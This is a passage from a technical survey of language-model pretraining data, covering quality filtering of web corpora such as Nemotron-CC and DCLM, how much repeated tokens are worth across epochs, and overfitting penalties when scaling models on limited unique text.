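The high-quality subset scored much higher than the others, but the run was too short to show much about the effect of its small size. The web share was 730 billion tokens, less than one pass over the subset's 1.1 trillion. FineWeb-Edu had only 0.2 trillion unique tokens, so the model must have seen its text nearly four times on average. This repetition was probably not the main reason for FineWeb-Edu's low score, because the looser version has over five times as much unique text and did no better.

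Filtering explains only part of the subset's lead over DCLM, because nearly half of the subset is synthetic question-and-answer text, in a format close to an exam's. Mizrahi and colleagues trained 7B models on parts of Nemotron-CC for 140 billion tokens. Training on only the real text gave an MMLU score of 28.8, and training on only the synthetic text gave 55.4.

For long runs, the most important result is that the full dataset and DCLM perform equally well at this length. If two datasets are equally good per token and one has four times the unique text, the larger one should give better results once the smaller one starts to repeat. Su and colleagues expected this to happen at 15 trillion tokens.

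### The 15-trillion-token run

They then trained an 8B model on 15 trillion tokens and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on the same number of tokens. The run had two phases. In the first 9 trillion tokens, 59% of the mix was web text of medium quality or better. In the last 6 trillion, 31% was web text, all of it from the top group or rewritten from it. The phases come from *Maximize Your Data's Potential* (Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), which found that training on varied text first and the best text last raised average accuracy by 3.4% over the same mix in random order.

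NVIDIA's model scored 70.3 on MMLU, against 65.3 for Llama. Over ten benchmarks including MMLU, NVIDIA's model averaged 64.7 and Llama 64.2. Without MMLU, both average 64.1, and Llama was ahead on six of the remaining nine benchmarks.

NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* credits the quantity of unique text, which "unlocks effective training over a long token horizon". The experiment can't support that claim, because nobody trained a model for 15 trillion tokens with DCLM in place of Nemotron-CC, so we don't know how much seven passes over DCLM would have hurt the model's performance. The omission is understandable, since each of the 1-trillion-token runs took about 40 hours on 1,024 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, and the missing comparison would have taken about 25 days on the same machines.

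Llama 3.1 8B is a poor substitute for it. Meta used different data throughout, and Nemotron-CC supplied only 7.2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in NVIDIA's own run. Llama was probably not short of unique text either, since Meta's corpus was large enough for roughly a single pass. Llama may well have seen more distinct text than NVIDIA's model, even though it scored lower on MMLU. The synthetic exam-like text is a more likely cause of a gain on one exam than extra unique text. Neither team removed benchmark questions from its training text, which makes small gaps even harder to interpret.

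The run shows that Nemotron-CC is good enough to train a competitive 8B model at this length, with web text that repeats little. Testing whether a stricter, smaller dataset would have done worse would require experiments that vary only the filter.

### Does the best filter loosen as runs get longer?

The first careful test, *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024), used models that learn to match images with captions. The models trained for between 32 million and 640 million samples, starting from a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. In a run of 128 million samples, a popular filter that keeps the best tenth of the pairs gave accuracy 7.5 points higher than the unfiltered pool. Past about 450 million samples, the unfiltered pool gave higher accuracy. By then, a model trained on the filtered set had seen each pair more than thirty times.

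Goyal and colleagues explained this with a formula in which the error after n samples is

error = a × n^b + d

The constants are a and d, and b is negative. The further b is below zero, the faster the error falls, so b measures how useful the data is. They assumed that b halves with every τ repetitions of the same data. In their fits, the best tenth of the data started with b = −0.18 and the fourth-best tenth with b = −0.10. After four passes, another pass over the best tenth was worth less than a first pass over the fourth-best. The preferred filter therefore kept the top 10% in runs of up to 100 million samples, the top 20% up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

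These exact thresholds don't carry over to text, because those models learn by comparing every pair in a batch with every other pair, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size. The mechanism could still apply to language models, and two groups at Apple have since looked for it there.

Mizrahi and colleagues ranked the documents of Nemotron-CC by their similarity to benchmark questions, then trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of it. When they chose the best model size for each amount of compute, the top 3% was best below 10²¹ operations, the top 10% around 10²², and the top 30% beyond 10²³. None of these runs repeated text, so the decay that Goyal's group described can't be the cause. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from noisier text that would be wasted on small ones. Their fitted curve for the best percentage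 to keep, F, is

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the training compute. Ten times the compute raises the best percentage by a factor of about 1.8.

At the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, the curve gives 99%, which would mean almost no filtering, but this extrapolates far beyond the data. The same team repeated the analysis on RefinedWeb and got a flatter curve, which gives 23% at the same compute. The direction of the trend looks more reliable than any particular percentage.

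Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, doubt even that the best percentage rises with compute. They filtered a 32-trillion-token web collection with several classifiers and also avoided repetition. After allowing for noise, they saw no clear link between compute and the best percentage, and they attributed Mizrahi's result to extrapolation. But training their largest listed model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on 120 billion tokens took only about 10²¹ operations. Mizrahi's group saw the best percentage first change, from 3% to 10%, at about that scale, so the results are compatible. The criticism about extrapolation does apply to the 30% figure, which relies on extending the curves.

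The trend is much weaker when the extra compute goes into a longer run of the same model, which is how developers produce small models. For a model of 6.6 billion parameters, Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best percentage grows only as the 0.13 power of the number of tokens. Their fit gives 13% for 15 trillion tokens, while the curve for well-proportioned models gives 35% at the same compute. So model size affects the best filter more than run length does.

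However, a developer who follows the 13% advice in a run of 15 trillion tokens has to repeat text. The filter would leave about 0.84 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, so the run would go through them about 18 times, or about 9 times if other sources supplied half the mix. The experiments behind the fit used only fresh text, so they don't show whether the strict filter would still be best with this much repetition.

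Fang and colleagues tested that case by comparing ten passes over a sample of DCLM with one pass over a sample of RefinedWeb ten times as large. DCLM is the top 10% of RefinedWeb by classifier score, so this compares a strict filter with repetition to a loose filter without it. The strict filter gave better results at every compute budget they tried, provided they raised the weight decay, a training setting that pulls the parameters towards zero and discourages memorising. Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on 252 billion tokens. At the usual weight decay, ten passes over DCLM scored an average of 0.489 on 22 tasks. Doubling the weight decay raised that to 0.523, while one pass over ten times as much DCLM text scored 0.550.

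This is the most direct evidence that strictly filtered text can hold up under heavy repetition, and it suggests that a 15-trillion-token run on DCLM might have gone better than Su and colleagues feared. But the test models saw 20 tokens per parameter, and Fang and colleagues found that the strict dataset holds up better under repetition as that ratio rises. An 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens sees 1,900 per parameter, so it is an easier case. A 405B model would have only 2.5 unique DCLM tokens per parameter, about the same as the 12.6B model in its ten-pass run, and would repeat them fifteen times instead of ten. Fang and colleagues also expect a few passes over RefinedWeb to beat many passes over DCLM when text is much scarcer than compute.

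Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme case, raw Common Crawl with no filter. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions of it. They then trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on the raw sample and on each filtered version, for as many passes as helped, and measured the loss on three outside collections of English text. Models of 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on the raw sample, but the smallest models never did.

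The strictest filter was unlikely to win here because it left only 14 million tokens of the sample. RefinedWeb, which kept 13%, is a fairer comparison, and the raw text beat it too. But the raw text needed more passes to win as the sample grew. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it took one pass over the 670-million-token sample, about three over 2 billion tokens and about ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes.

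Extending these results to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ operations. With four passes over the data, that is enough compute to train a model of roughly 170 trillion parameters. The largest run they cite used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, two thousand times less. They extrapolate from samples 24,000 times smaller than the full crawl, and samples that small contain few of its many duplicates. Still, the estimate suggests that filtering will help in runs far larger than any they cite, and they expect filters to remain useful while compute is scarce.

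For the runs that developers can afford now, the evidence favours a fairly strict filter for small models and a looser one for large models. A two-phase run like NVIDIA's doesn't need a single filter, because it uses medium-quality text for volume and saves the best for the end. Other runs use only high-quality text and repeat it. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) trained two small mixture-of-experts models for four passes over the high-quality part of a later Nemotron-CC release, about 570 billion unique tokens. It cites the same team's earlier finding that repeating good text can beat a single pass over a larger, weaker corpus. The paper's first training stage was only 2.28 trillion tokens long, and a 15-trillion-token run would need about 26 passes over the same corpus.

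## What a repeated token is worth

Whether a long run can go over the same trillion tokens fifteen times depends on how much a model still learns from text it has already seen. Until 2023 there was little evidence either way, because most large language models had trained for a single pass. The main exception was Galactica, a family of science models from 2022. Its training went over 106 billion unique tokens 4.25 times and stopped when held-out loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth pass. There was no matching model trained on fresh text, so the run showed that repetition could work but not how much less the model learned than it would have from new text.

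Muennighoff and colleagues made that comparison in a paper they released in May 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. The paper is the source of the rule of thumb that a model can train on the same data about four times and perform almost as well as if all the text had been new.

### The same compute with less text

The 400 or so runs took about 3 million GPU-hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, and most of them used C4, a filtered collection of web text. The models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, and the longest run processed 900 billion tokens.

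In the central experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues fixed the model's size and the total number of tokens, and so the compute, and varied only how much of the text was unique. They did this at three scales, each with about 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio: 2.8 billion parameters with 55 billion tokens, 4.2 billion with 84 billion, and 8.7 billion with 178 billion. The largest model read 178 billion unique tokens once in one run, 44 billion four times in another, and 4 billion 44 times in the most extreme. Each smaller dataset was a subset of the larger ones, and the team reshuffled the text before every pass.

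The 8.7B model trained for four passes over the same 44 billion tokens had a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than the model trained on 178 billion unique tokens. The team also tested the models on 19 language tasks, rescaling the scores so that 0 means no better than guessing and 100 means perfect.

| Epochs | 2.8B model | 4.2B model | 8.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 26.3 |
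| 3 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 24.3 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 19.9 | 22.5 | 26.1 |
| 7 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| 14 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| 44 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 18.3 |

Scores held up to about four epochs, then declined gradually before collapsing somewhere between 14 and 44. The cut-off at four is approximate, because the 8.7B column comes from one run per row, and the model trained for three epochs scored 2.5 points below the one trained for four, which can only be noise. The smaller models' scores are averages over five random seeds, and they fall by less than two points even at 14 epochs. On OSCAR, a second, noisier web collection, the 8.7B model did best at five epochs. The table shows that any loss from a few repeats is too small for these tests to detect, but not that there is no loss.

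The team also saw the jump in held-out loss that had led Galactica's developers to stop training. It sometimes appeared when the team's largest models began a new pass over the data, but the loss then kept falling, so the team suspects that Galactica's developers stopped too early.

### The effective-data formula

To predict the loss of runs nobody has done, Muennighoff and colleagues converted each mixture of fresh and repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text, which they called effective data. Their assumption is that every pass over a text is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before it. The first pass counts in full, the second a little less, the third less again by the same proportion, and the total is the sum of a shrinking series. A smooth approximation to that sum is

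D' = U × (1 + r × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/r)))

where D' is the effective data, U the unique tokens, R the number of epochs, and r a constant fitted to experiments. D' then takes the place of D in the Chinchilla law. The team applied a similar discount to parameters when a model is too large for its unique text.

Fitting the formula to 182 runs of between 1 and 500 epochs gave an r of 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 94% of the one before. With r rounded to 15, the formula gives these values:

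| Epochs | Effective data | Average value of a repeated token | Value of a token in the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 U | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.72 U | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.59 U | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 10.5 U | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.9 U | 0.36 | 0.08 |

A value of 1 means that a repeated token is as good as a fresh one. While R is small compared with r, the formula is roughly D' = U × R, so repeats count almost in full. As R grows, the exponential term vanishes and D' approaches 16U. However long training lasts, a model can't get more from a corpus than it would from one pass over sixteen times as much fresh text. Muennighoff and colleagues put the end of meaningful gains at around 16 epochs, though the gains shrink gradually, with no sharp cutoff there.

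The formula slightly overestimates how much the paper's largest model gains from repeated tokens. For the 8.7B run with four epochs, it gives about 166 billion effective tokens, which with the paper's constants implies a loss 0.2% above the fresh run. The measured gap was 0.5%, which corresponds to about 150 billion effective tokens. The loss curve is so flat at this length that small differences in loss correspond to large differences in tokens, and closing the 0.5% gap by adding text would take something like 30 billion fresh tokens.

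### The formula at 15 trillion tokens

Suppose a developer fills a 15-trillion-token run entirely from DCLM, with its 1 trillion unique tokens. Then R is 15, so there are 14 repeats:

- 14/15 = 0.933, and e^(−0.933) = 0.393
- 15 × (1 − 0.393) = 9.1
- D' = 1 trillion × (1 + 9.1) = 10.1 trillion tokens

The same calculation gives 14.2 trillion for Nemotron-CC, counting only its 4.4 trillion unique real tokens. It gives 3.2 trillion for FineWeb-Edu's 0.2 trillion, which is almost exactly the ceiling.

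These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The longest run used to fit the formula was 900 billion tokens, about a seventeenth of 15 trillion. The runs that compared fresh and repeated text at equal compute had about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens has about 1,900.

The value of r is also uncertain. Muennighoff's team estimated it at 15.4, but got 2.9 when they dropped the discount on excess parameters. Lovelace and colleagues attributed part of the problem to the Chinchilla constants, which Muennighoff's team had fitted to DeepMind's runs and which described the team's own single-epoch runs poorly. With constants refitted to the team's runs and no discount on parameters, r was 23.8. In new experiments on a different web dataset, r was 7.8 at the usual weight decay and 14.0 at ten times that strength. The next table repeats the calculation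 for values of r across this range, with effective data in trillions of tokens.

| Unique tokens | Epochs | r = 7.8 | r = 15 | r = 23.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4T (Nemotron-CC) | 3.4 | 13.5 | 14.2 | 14.5 |
| 1T (DCLM) | 15 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| 0.2T (FineWeb-Edu) | 75 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

At three or four epochs the choice of r hardly matters. At fifteen it matters a good deal.

These amounts can be converted into losses with the Chinchilla constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from DeepMind's runs. With r at 15, using DCLM instead of 15 trillion fresh tokens raises the loss by about 0.005 nats, and using FineWeb-Edu raises it by about 0.024. Nemotron-CC's loss is about 0.004 nats lower than DCLM's, or 0.008 if r is 7.8. Doubling a fresh 15-trillion-token run lowers the loss by 0.007. The constants that Lovelace and colleagues refitted to the 2023 runs make all these figures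 about 45% larger, so their proportions stay the same. If the formula holds for runs this long, and if the two datasets are equally good per token, the extra unique text in Nemotron-CC lowers the loss about as much as making the run between 1.5 times and slightly more than twice as long. A modest difference in text quality could outweigh this benefit.

For a model of fixed size, the formula also shows whether compute or unique text is the tighter limit. With 4.4 trillion unique tokens, a run 10% longer adds 8.9% to the effective data, while 10% more unique text in a run of the same length adds only 0.9%, so compute is clearly the limit. With 1 trillion, the gains are 5.6% and 3.9%, so compute is still slightly more limiting. With 0.2 trillion, they are 0.3% and 9.6%, so text is the limit. The two gains are equal at about 19 epochs, or at about 10 if r is 7.8 and about 30 if r is 23.8. By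 this estimate, a run can repeat its text far more than four times before text becomes the tighter limit, provided the extra passes do no harm.

### Two baselines

The 8.7B model that read 44 billion tokens four times looks like a success or a failure depending on the comparison.

For a developer with 44 billion tokens and no way of getting more, the alternative to repeating is to stop after one pass. By the team's constants, the loss of that run would be about 0.10 nats higher than that of the model trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. Four passes left a gap of only about 0.01 nats, so the three repeats recovered roughly nine-tenths of what fresh text would have gained. Compared with a single pass, repeating almost always helps at first, and the gains can be very large when text is extremely scarce. With only 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues cut the loss from 8.10 to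 3.72 by making the model about twenty times larger and training it for 59 epochs instead of one.

If the developer could obtain another 134 billion tokens, perhaps by loosening a filter, repetition should be compared with training on fresh text at equal compute. By that comparison, repetition raises the loss, in this case by 0.01 nats.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, set out both baselines and used them to define the value of a repeated token:

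value = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

U_eq is the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss in one pass as training with repeats. The value of a repeated token is the gain over a single pass, measured in fresh tokens, divided by the number of repeated tokens that produced it. A value of 1 means the repeats were as good as fresh text, and 0 means they were useless. For the 8.7B model, the measured loss gives a value of roughly 0.8.

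They then measured this value in models of 23 to 361 million parameters, comparing each repeated run with one-epoch runs of the same model. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one at every token budget they tried. This agrees well with the 0.97 from the 2023 formula, but small errors in the measured loss can change the estimate a lot. In a separate test, a 59-million-parameter model made two passes over 25 billion tokens and reached a loss of 1.0308 bits per byte, compared with 1.0296 for 50 billion fresh tokens. That gives a value of 0.85. An error of 0.002 bits per byte, about the smallest difference Chai and Xiong trust, could put the value anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

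Results that appear to conflict often come from experiments with different baselines or very different amounts of repetition. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023) reports a substantial gap between models trained on repeated and on fresh text, even with dropout, which discourages memorising by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. But the experiment trained on the same 134 million tokens 256 times. Muennighoff's 2023 formula gives those 34 billion processed tokens an effective size of only about 2.1 billion, so it also predicts a large gap.

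### How far the four-epoch rule reaches

Developers have used the rule to justify repeating data. The report on *Manacá-1B* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese model, cites it in support of about two passes over 20.1 billion unique tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues point to the code models in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), which had a training set of more than 900 billion tokens, as a successful example of repetition in the trillion-token range.

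The rule is applied more widely than it was originally tested. The original evidence comes from general web text, at one ratio of tokens to parameters, with the whole corpus repeated equally often. The safe number of passes also depends on the kind of text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) tests single subjects within a larger mixture, keeping each subject's share of the tokens fixed and replacing unique text with repeats. Repeated mathematics was nearly as good as new mathematics up to about four passes. For Wikipedia, two passes did little harm but heavier repetition was clearly worse. For code and medical text, the loss rose as repeats replaced unique text.

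The value of a repeated token may also depend on the model. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the 2023 formula but let r vary. In models of 14 to 600 million parameters, r fell as the model grew and as the number of unique tokens per parameter rose. They extrapolate that four epochs is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained near the Chinchilla ratio, and that larger models should repeat less. For an 8B model with 1 trillion unique tokens, their constants give an r of about 0.6, so fifteen passes would be worth about 1.6 trillion fresh tokens instead of 10.1 trillion.

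This figure deserves little confidence. It extends the fit to a model thirteen times larger than any Qin and colleagues trained, and Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend, with repeats worth more as tokens per parameter increased. They suspect the difference comes from the method. Qin's team inferred the value of repeats from a fitted law, which turns small errors in loss into large errors in effective data, whereas Chai and Xiong read it from measured curves. The training settings also differed, since Qin's team tuned the weight decay and Chai and Xiong used none. Direct measurement seems more reliable, but Chai and Xiong's largest model had only 361 million parameters. Nobody has measured the value of a fifteenth pass in an 8B model at 1,900 tokens per parameter.

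### Loss that rises

Whatever the value of r, the 2023 formula predicts that repeating data can only lower the loss or leave it level, because effective data is never less than U and each extra pass adds to it. Real losses sometimes rise, as Muennighoff and colleagues saw in their own 44-epoch runs, where the loss turned upward partway through training. They left most such runs out of the fit. They also tried a version of the formula that allows repetition to do harm, but it predicted the ordinary gains from repetition less well.

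Their defence was that a developer can stop training when the loss stops improving. This is hard in a large run, because the developer normally plans the fall in the learning rate around a fixed length and so has to choose the number of epochs in advance. The omission also means that r describes only runs that went well. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than the single pass, a result the formula rules out.

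## When repetition does harm: model size and the number of epochs

A model trained many times on the same text starts to memorise it, and past some point its predictions on other text get worse. How soon this happens depends mostly on the amount of unique text per parameter. An 8B model can probably train on one trillion tokens fifteen times with little harm, but a 405B model probably can't. The main evidence comes from two 2026 studies that measured the harm directly, one by Lovelace and colleagues at Cornell University and the other by Chai and Xiong.

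### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law to runs that read their text once. They then used the law to predict the loss of runs with several epochs, as if every repeated token were fresh, and measured how far the real losses exceeded the prediction. The excess rose with each extra pass, and it was larger for larger models and smaller datasets. Their simplest formula for it adds one term to the Chinchilla law:

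L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × R)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

U × R is the token budget, so the data term counts a repeated token as if it were new. The last term is the overfitting penalty, which has one new constant, P. The penalty is zero for a single epoch and grows with every extra epoch. Because the gains in the data term shrink while the penalty keeps growing, the predicted loss falls to a minimum and then rises. The 2023 formula of Muennighoff and colleagues can't produce that increase.

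The experiments used FineWeb, a filtered web collection, with nine model sizes from 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, and up to 16 epochs. The runs with repetition used only models of 25 to 500 million parameters and at most 800 million unique tokens. P was 0.023 nats.

For the 81 repeated runs, the formula with this one extra constant explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula. A version with four constants explained 99%. In that version, the penalty grows as the 1.7 power of the number of extra passes, so each additional pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

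The team then refitted the formulas to Muennighoff's published runs, which it had not used to design them. The one-constant penalty explained 94% of the variation among the repeated runs, compared with 84% to 87% for the two versions of the 2023 formula. But the fitted P was only 0.0029, an eighth of its value in the team's own runs, so the form of the penalty carries over to other experiments much better than its size does.

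Picking a good configuration in advance is a harder test of a law. For each of three combinations of unique text and compute, the team used the Chinchilla law, the 2023 formula and its own four-constant law to predict the best model, then trained all the predicted models. The table gives each model's size, number of epochs and perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is e raised to the loss in nats, so lower is better.

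| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | Chinchilla law | 2023 formula | Overfitting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280M, 12 epochs: 25.31 | 500M, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
| 500M | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390M, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550M, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500M | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700M, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950M, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

In each comparison, the penalty law's configuration used a larger model and fewer epochs, and it reached a lower loss. In the last row, the 2.2B model's loss was 0.14 nats lower than the 700M model's, a very large gap for two runs that used the same text and compute.

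The evidence on abilities is weaker. The team measured the average loss on the correct answers to 19 benchmarks, and its models had the lowest loss in every row, 0.04 to 0.07 bits per byte below the Chinchilla picks. But when it trained the 700M model in the middle row a second time, the perplexity barely changed (18.52) while the benchmark loss rose from 1.30 to 1.36, so benchmark differences of this size could be noise.

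### One variable for the cost

Chai and Xiong measured the harm by a different route. They compared each repeated run with a run of the same model on the same number of fresh tokens, and called the difference in held-out loss the excess loss. The comparison needs no fitted law. Their main grid had five model sizes from 23 to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, and 1 to 16 epochs, all on Common Crawl text. For the 113 repeated runs where the excess was large enough to measure, it followed

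excess loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1) × N/U

in bits per byte. The variable z is the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. For the ten-token corpus and the five-parameter model that reads it three times, there are two extra passes and two unique tokens per parameter, so z is 1. Because the exponent is close to 1, doubling z roughly doubles the cost.

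This is the same combination of quantities as in the Cornell penalty. The two studies used different datasets, training algorithms and ways of measuring the excess, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that z is the right variable. In the main grid, model size mattered only through its effect on z, provided N included the embeddings, which store a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Embeddings make up about half of the smallest model and 15% of the largest.

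A token is about four bytes long, so 0.01 bits per byte is roughly 0.03 nats per token, the unit the Chinchilla law uses for loss.

Chai and Xiong also asked when repeated text loses most of its value. They defined the critical epoch count as the number of epochs at which the repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones, and found

critical epoch count ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

The critical number of epochs is four or five for runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten for runs of 300, and it hardly depends on model size. It rises with the length of the run because, for the same number of epochs, a longer run has more unique text per parameter. More unique text reduces the harm from repetition faster than it reduces the benefit of fresh text. A model may still be improving past the critical number, but a developer who could get fresh text would be giving up a lot by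 repeating.

### Why studies disagreed about model size

Because z depends on N/U, the effect of model size depends on whether the amount of unique text grows with the model. Chai and Xiong tested both cases.

In the first experiment, eight models of 14 million to 2 billion parameters trained on the same 1 billion unique tokens. Each entry below is the change in held-out loss compared with the same model after one epoch, in thousandths of a bit per byte. A negative number means repetition helped.

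| Model | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 16 epochs | 32 epochs | Best epoch count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127M | −46 | −74 | −88 | −91 | −87 | 15.3 |
| 252M | −48 | −77 | −85 | −76 | −56 | 7.9 |
| 511M | −67 | −101 | −102 | −70 | −9 | 5.8 |
| 1B | −63 | −91 | −68 | +19 | +191 | 4.1 |
| 2B | −65 | −90 | −45 | +120 | +496 | 3.6 |

The larger models gained more from the second epoch than the smaller ones, but they reached their best loss sooner and then got worse much faster. After 32 epochs, the 2B model's loss was half a bit per byte higher than after one. For the three models smaller than 127M, loss had not clearly risen even after 64 epochs.

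In the other experiment, each model had 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, so larger models had more text. The best number of epochs on Common Crawl stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 across seven model sizes, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For GitHub code, the best number was lower and drifted down from 3.1 to 2.5. After 12 epochs, the models trained on Common Crawl were still better than after one, while those trained on code were clearly worse. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* likewise found no single threshold that fits every subject.

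The best number of epochs may not stay at about four for much larger models. Between 23 million and 1.2 billion parameters, the embeddings' share of the model falls from half to a small fraction, which halves z at a given number of epochs. According to the fitted constants, the gain from additional tokens also halves over this range, so the two changes cancel. In larger models, the embeddings' share can't fall much further, but the gain from additional tokens keeps falling. The law therefore implies that very large models with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter do best with fewer than four epochs.

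These two experiments explain a conflict between two earlier results. In 2023, *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* reported that repetition does more harm to larger models, while Muennighoff and colleagues found that four epochs were safe at all three model sizes they compared. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* kept the text fixed while enlarging the model, so z rose in proportion to size. Its 134 million unique tokens, repeated 256 times, would give even a model of 10 million parameters a z of 19. Muennighoff's team kept the run at about 20 tokens per parameter, so four epochs left five unique tokens per parameter and a z of 0.6 at every size. Under the law of Chai and Xiong, the penalty for that is about 0.01 bits per byte, which is hard to see in benchmark scores.

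So the four-epoch rule applies to runs near the Chinchilla ratio. If a developer enlarges the model without finding more text, the safe number of epochs will probably fall.

### The cost at 15 trillion tokens

The next table applies Chai and Xiong's two formulas to runs of 15 trillion tokens. This is an extrapolation, because they fitted the formulas to models of at most 361 million parameters. One trillion unique tokens is about what DCLM holds, and 4.4 trillion is the amount of real text in Nemotron-CC.

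| Model | Unique tokens | Epochs | Unique tokens per parameter | z | Excess loss (bits per byte) | Critical epoch count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1T | 15 | 125 | 0.11 | 0.002 | 16 |
| 8B | 4.4T | 3.4 | 550 | 0.004 | under 0.001 | 16 |
| 405B | 1T | 15 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 0.13 | 6 |
| 405B | 4.4T | 3.4 | 11 | 0.22 | 0.004 | 6 |

For the 8B model, repeating one trillion tokens for fifteen epochs raised the loss by 0.002 bits per byte, or about 0.005 nats per token. The 2023 formula gives about the same increase. The run stays within its critical epoch count, so its repeated tokens are worth more than half as much as fresh ones.

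Training the 405B model on the same text for the same number of epochs raises its loss by 0.13 bits per byte, or about 0.36 nats. Under the Chinchilla law, only 0.075 nats of such a model's loss comes from its limited size and limited training text together, so the harm would outweigh any gain from further scaling. With 4.4 trillion unique tokens, the increase drops to 0.011 nats, slightly more than the increase from halving a 15-trillion-token run on fresh text. That is tolerable, though well above the 0.001 nats or less that the 2023 formula implies.

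The harm from repetition is so sensitive to the amount of unique text because U enters z twice. Fewer unique tokens mean both more epochs to fill the same budget and less unique text per parameter. For a run that repeats its text many times, z is approximately N × D/U², so halving the unique text roughly quadruples the harm. Under the full formula for z, a 405B model would need about 5.8 trillion unique tokens to keep the harm as low as it is for an 8B model with one trillion. A dataset that is ample for a small model can therefore be far too small for a large one, because it provides fewer unique tokens per parameter.

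The numbers are not equally reliable for the two models. For the 8B model, z and the epoch count are within the tested range, but the run has 1,900 tokens per parameter and the grid stopped at 300. For the 405B model, all the ratios are within the tested range, but the model is over a thousand times larger than any in the grid.

The largest model with a clean comparison is Muennighoff's 8.7B model, which was trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens. Chai and Xiong's law predicts an excess loss of about 0.03 nats for it, but the measured excess was about 0.01. The one-constant penalty of Lovelace and colleagues, with their P of 0.023, comes much closer, at 0.014. For the 405B model on one trillion tokens, that penalty is 0.13 nats, about a third of the first estimate. This is still more than the 0.05 nats the model would gain from 14 trillion extra fresh tokens, so the model would be worse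 after fifteen epochs than after one.

With the smaller P that the team fitted to Muennighoff's runs, the penalty would be only 0.016 nats, and fifteen epochs would be better than one. Using the Chinchilla constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the best number of epochs for a 405B model on one trillion tokens is about 2 with the larger P and about 11 with the smaller. For an 8B model, it is around 40 even with the larger P. The estimates for the large model are very uncertain, but both are below fifteen.

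The four-constant law fitted the small models best, but it fails at this scale. It predicts a penalty of about 6 nats for the 405B model, three times the model's expected loss.

### Where extra compute should go

A developer with a fixed stock of unique text and more compute than one pass requires can use that compute to train a larger model or to train for more epochs. The three groups gave different answers about how to divide it.

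Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that the developer should train a smaller model for more epochs than the Chinchilla law gives. Lovelace and colleagues concluded the opposite, and traced the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants in Muennighoff's 2023 analysis. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among the Muennighoff team's 29 single-epoch runs, while refitted constants explained 99%.

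The poor constants affected the 2023 formula's advice because its discount on excess parameters was partly making up for their errors. The refit raised the constant that controls the discount from 5.3 to 3,294, which in effect turns the discount off. With no penalty on large models, the formula favoured larger models and fewer epochs than the Chinchilla law does for 25 billion unique tokens.

Chai and Xiong found that model size and the number of epochs should grow together up to a limit. In their fitted loss surface, the best run keeps 16 to 24 tokens per parameter, slightly below the best ratio for fresh text, so model size and epoch count each grow roughly with the square root of compute. The gains end near the critical epoch count. Beyond it, extra compute raises the loss however it is divided between the two, at least within the range of their grid.

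| Unique tokens | Best model size | Best epoch count | Compute at the limit (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 164M | 5.3 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1B | 297M | 5.6 | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1.5B | 361M (the grid's largest) | 6.1 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |

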